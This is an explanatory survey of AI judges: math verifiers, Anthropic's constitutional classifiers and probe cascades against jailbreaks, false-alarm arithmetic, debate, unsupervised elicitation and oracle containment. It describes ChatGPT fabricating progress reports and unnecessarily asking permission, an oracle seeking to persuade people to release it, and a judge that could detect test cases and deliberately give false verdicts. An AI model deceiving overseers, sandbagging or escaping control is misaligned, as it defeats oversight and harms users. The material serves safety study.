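A judge can also reason in writing and then give a fixed verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, compared three ways of scoring a solution to a math problem. A conventional classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 without writing anything. A direct verifier uses the probability of one word:

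score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, "Is the answer correct?")

A reasoning verifier checks the solution step by step in writing, and the program then reads the probability of "Yes" given both the solution and the check. Because a written check can contain mistakes, the program averages this probability over 32 checks.

The direct verifier matched or slightly outperformed the classifier, so replacing a number with a word made little difference. The written check helped more. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution applied the discount to $10 instead of $20, giving a total of $8 instead of $16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.0015.

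The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in four MMLU subjects. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote several solutions to each question, and a verifier trained only on grade-school math picked one.

| Subject | Single solution, no verifier | Classifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
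| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the gain came from having a trained verifier at all. Reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains in the harder subjects. It also took a lot of computation. Each college question had 32 solutions with 32 written checks each, or 1,024 checks in total.

Training helped even judges that reasoned. Small Gemma models trained as verifiers did better than a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, although Gemini was more capable and also wrote 32 checks per solution. Gemini had written the checks used to train the verifiers, but it was given a correct solution when it wrote them. The researchers kept only checks that reached the right verdict. Without the correct solution, that filter would have let through many bad checks, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time.

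*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies verifiers to subjects where a simple rule can't check an answer against the reference. It trains the verifiers without step-by-step explanations and uses a verifier's confidence in its verdict as the reward for the model that wrote the answer.

### Classifiers that guard a chatbot

A safety classifier has to judge every conversation while the user waits, so long written assessments are impractical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its labels come from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules covering what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what isn't, such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

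1. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each rule, which supplies labelled examples.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and add known jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around a model's safety training.
3. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.
4. They train two classifiers on this data. One judges the user's message. The other estimates, after every token of the reply, whether the whole reply will be harmful, and the program stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

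In a test using jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it often refused requests unnecessarily and required a lot of computation, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

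Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge using only a prompt, including one version that reasoned step by step. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. As with the math verifiers, training on the task helped more than reasoning without that training.

Sharma and colleagues report that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry-related questions, so a chemist's refusal rate would probably be higher than the 0.38% average.

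*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version, which reads the request and the reply together because a reply in coded language can look harmless by itself. This version also uses much less compute because it is a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can have many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything.

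In an early version of the cascade, the first stage was a small language model, which accounted for about 77% of the total cost. The final version replaces it with a linear probe, which multiplies the chatbot's own activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The chatbot has already computed these activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the program then combined the two logits:

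final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Fixed labels caused a problem in training the probe, because each label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's scores towards 50% throughout the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tokens that the probe already rated as harmful, so the opening counted for little. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score wouldn't stop a reply.

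The table compares the cost and refusal rates of four designs on real traffic. Cost is relative to the first row.

| Design | Relative cost | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

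Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the table, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new one reduced refusals by about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted all refused queries, some of which may have been harmful. The final design's clearer advantages are its lower computing needs and its resistance to attack. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

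*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, studies a similar cascade. The probe has two thresholds, and a language model that needs more compute judges only the cases that fall between them. The designer can control how much compute the system uses by changing the gap between the thresholds, since a wider gap sends more cases to the language model.

### When harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare enough. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.001, or about 1,000, false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. In general,

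share of alarms that are real = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps π and d fixed and varies f.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

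Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, the 8.7% would rise only to 9.1%. The false-alarm rate in the example is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues generally set their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Refusing 1,000 harmless requests in a million is a small nuisance, but if the operator closed the accounts behind all 1,095 alarms, about 91% of the closures would punish someone for a harmless request.

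A second judge can help by checking each alarm. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 86 true and 50 false alarms remain. Now 63% of the alarms are real, but the system misses 14 or 15 harmful exchanges instead of 5. This assumes the second judge is no more likely than usual to make a mistake where the first one did. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, which helps explain why the probe and classifier worked better together.

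Rarity also makes the detection rate hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain one harmful exchange on average, so researchers test on attacks they have collected or constructed, and real attacks may differ. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth examining. This can save much work, but it may miss kinds of harm that neither the classifiers nor the reasoning models recognize.

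### Harms that aren't on the list

A classifier trained on rules about weapons won't flag a chatbot for giving a user code that deletes all their data. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation where a chatbot did this. Sheahan's AI judges had no list of failures to look for. They searched real ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT might have caused it. For each problem, the judge wrote a diagnosis, quoted evidence and gave a severity score from 0 to 7. The models then grouped the diagnoses to find common themes.

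In one conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up reports of its progress. In another, it ended eight replies in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. None of those replies was a problem on its own, so a classifier that judged single replies would probably have passed them all.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. GPT-5's severity scores matched human experts' scores more closely than those of the older models o3 and o1 did. More reasoning also improved the match, but by less. Because the search depends on unhappy users, it would tend to miss a chatbot that flatters people or gives them harmful help they welcome.

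A designer can combine fixed labels with free text by adding "other" to the list of harms and requiring the judge to give a quotation and a written reason whenever it picks that option. The program can check that the quotation appears in the text being judged, and people can read the reasons in batches. If the same reason keeps coming up, they can add it to the list. With the method Sharma and colleagues used, the designer would also use the new entry to generate training examples.

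A judge may pick "other" too rarely, since models tend to choose a listed option that looks close over "none of these". It may also label an unfamiliar harm "safe". The designer should therefore also have people read a sample of the exchanges that passed.

### Debate over given answers

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The arguments are free text, but the verdict is a choice between two answers. Debate may help a judge who couldn't answer the question alone, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

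McAleese and colleagues point out that the early debate experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In one of these experiments, Khan and others (2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is encouraging, because more persuasive models could have misled the judges more easily. But the researchers supplied the answers, one of which was always correct, so the experiment didn't test how judges handle a debate in which both sides are wrong.

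On an open question, the debaters have to propose the answers themselves, so the accuracy identity applies. If they propose a right answer for 70% of questions and the judge picks it 85% of the time (invented numbers), overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%. In the other 30% of debates, both answers are wrong but one can still win convincingly, so the judge needs the option to reject both. The judge should also hear each debate with the answers in both orders, because models can favor an answer for its position.

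A critique can turn an open task into debates over yes-or-no questions. If a critic reports a bug in a particular line of code, two models can argue over whether the bug is real. "Yes" and "no" cover every possibility, so the choices always include the right answer. The debate might filter out bugs that the critic invents, but it wouldn't reveal the ones it overlooks. McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than a debate, though they didn't test debate.

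### Questions that people can't label

All these judges depend at some point on people who know the right answer, but for some questions nobody does. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to give true/false verdicts without labels (unsupervised elicitation) or with labels only for easier questions. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods work under realistic difficulties.

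One method, contrast-consistent search, shows why this is hard. The program shows a model each claim twice, once followed by "yes, it is true" and once by "no, it isn't", and records the activations. It then trains a probe to turn them into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which rewards confidence. Neither term measures truth, so if "yes" sounds liberal and "no" sounds conservative, a probe that detects political leaning can reach a loss of zero just as easily as one that detects truth.

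Canavan and colleagues found this problem in practice. When they added irrelevant features, such as unusual punctuation, to math solutions, the methods did worse, especially when the features were easy for the model to detect. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even though the prompt specified something else.

They also found that the methods worked poorly when one class was rare. In one test, the models had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the training examples were malicious, partly because they relied on features such as length. They often did worse when only 1% of the examples, or none, were malicious. A safety classifier also has to detect a rare class, but these methods had no labels to correct them.

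The third difficulty was questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with political value judgments, which a good method should score near the middle. Most methods were at least as confident about the value judgments as about the math, and one labelled every liberal answer correct. The formula above helps explain this kind of failure because it penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while a confident wrong verdict can have a loss of 0.

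Combining several probes or adding labelled easy questions sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three problems. Some of the tests were artificial, especially the mix of math and politics, but the researchers' main worry applies to any method of this kind. If people can't label the answers, they can't measure a judge's accuracy, and the judge may keep giving wrong verdicts until something goes badly wrong.

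### Limiting what an untrusted system can convey

Another argument for fixed verdicts is about safety rather than accuracy. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle wants to escape human control and could write a message that would persuade someone to release it. One of their remedies is to let it choose only from a list of answers that people have already judged safe, so that it can't send a message it wrote itself.

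A choice among m answers carries at most log₂ m bits of information. The limit is one bit for a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict and three bits for Sheahan's severity score, which has eight possible values. A 200-token critique from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry about 3,300 bits, which leaves far more room for manipulation.

The limit applies to each answer, so several answers together can exceed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. People could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. This is safe only if people can check and reward the first 5 bits before they ask for the rest. An oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, or the oracle could spread a message over many questions.

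A short list also doesn't make the oracle's answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke would encourage correct answers with a reward based on what happens afterwards. If the question is which of m companies' shares will do best next week, the reward is

R = (m − r) ÷ (m − 1)

where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Even this can go wrong, because investors who hear the answer may buy the shares and make the prediction come true. The method works best when knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is right.

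A safety judge limited to a one-bit verdict can still do damage by labeling a dangerous exchange "safe". A designer who distrusts the judge could let it reason in writing but show people only the verdict. This would keep the benefit of reasoning and limit what the judge can convey, but people would lose an explanation that might expose a mistake. They would have to test the judge on cases with known answers instead, and a judge that recognized those cases could answer them correctly and still deliberately give false verdicts on the rest.
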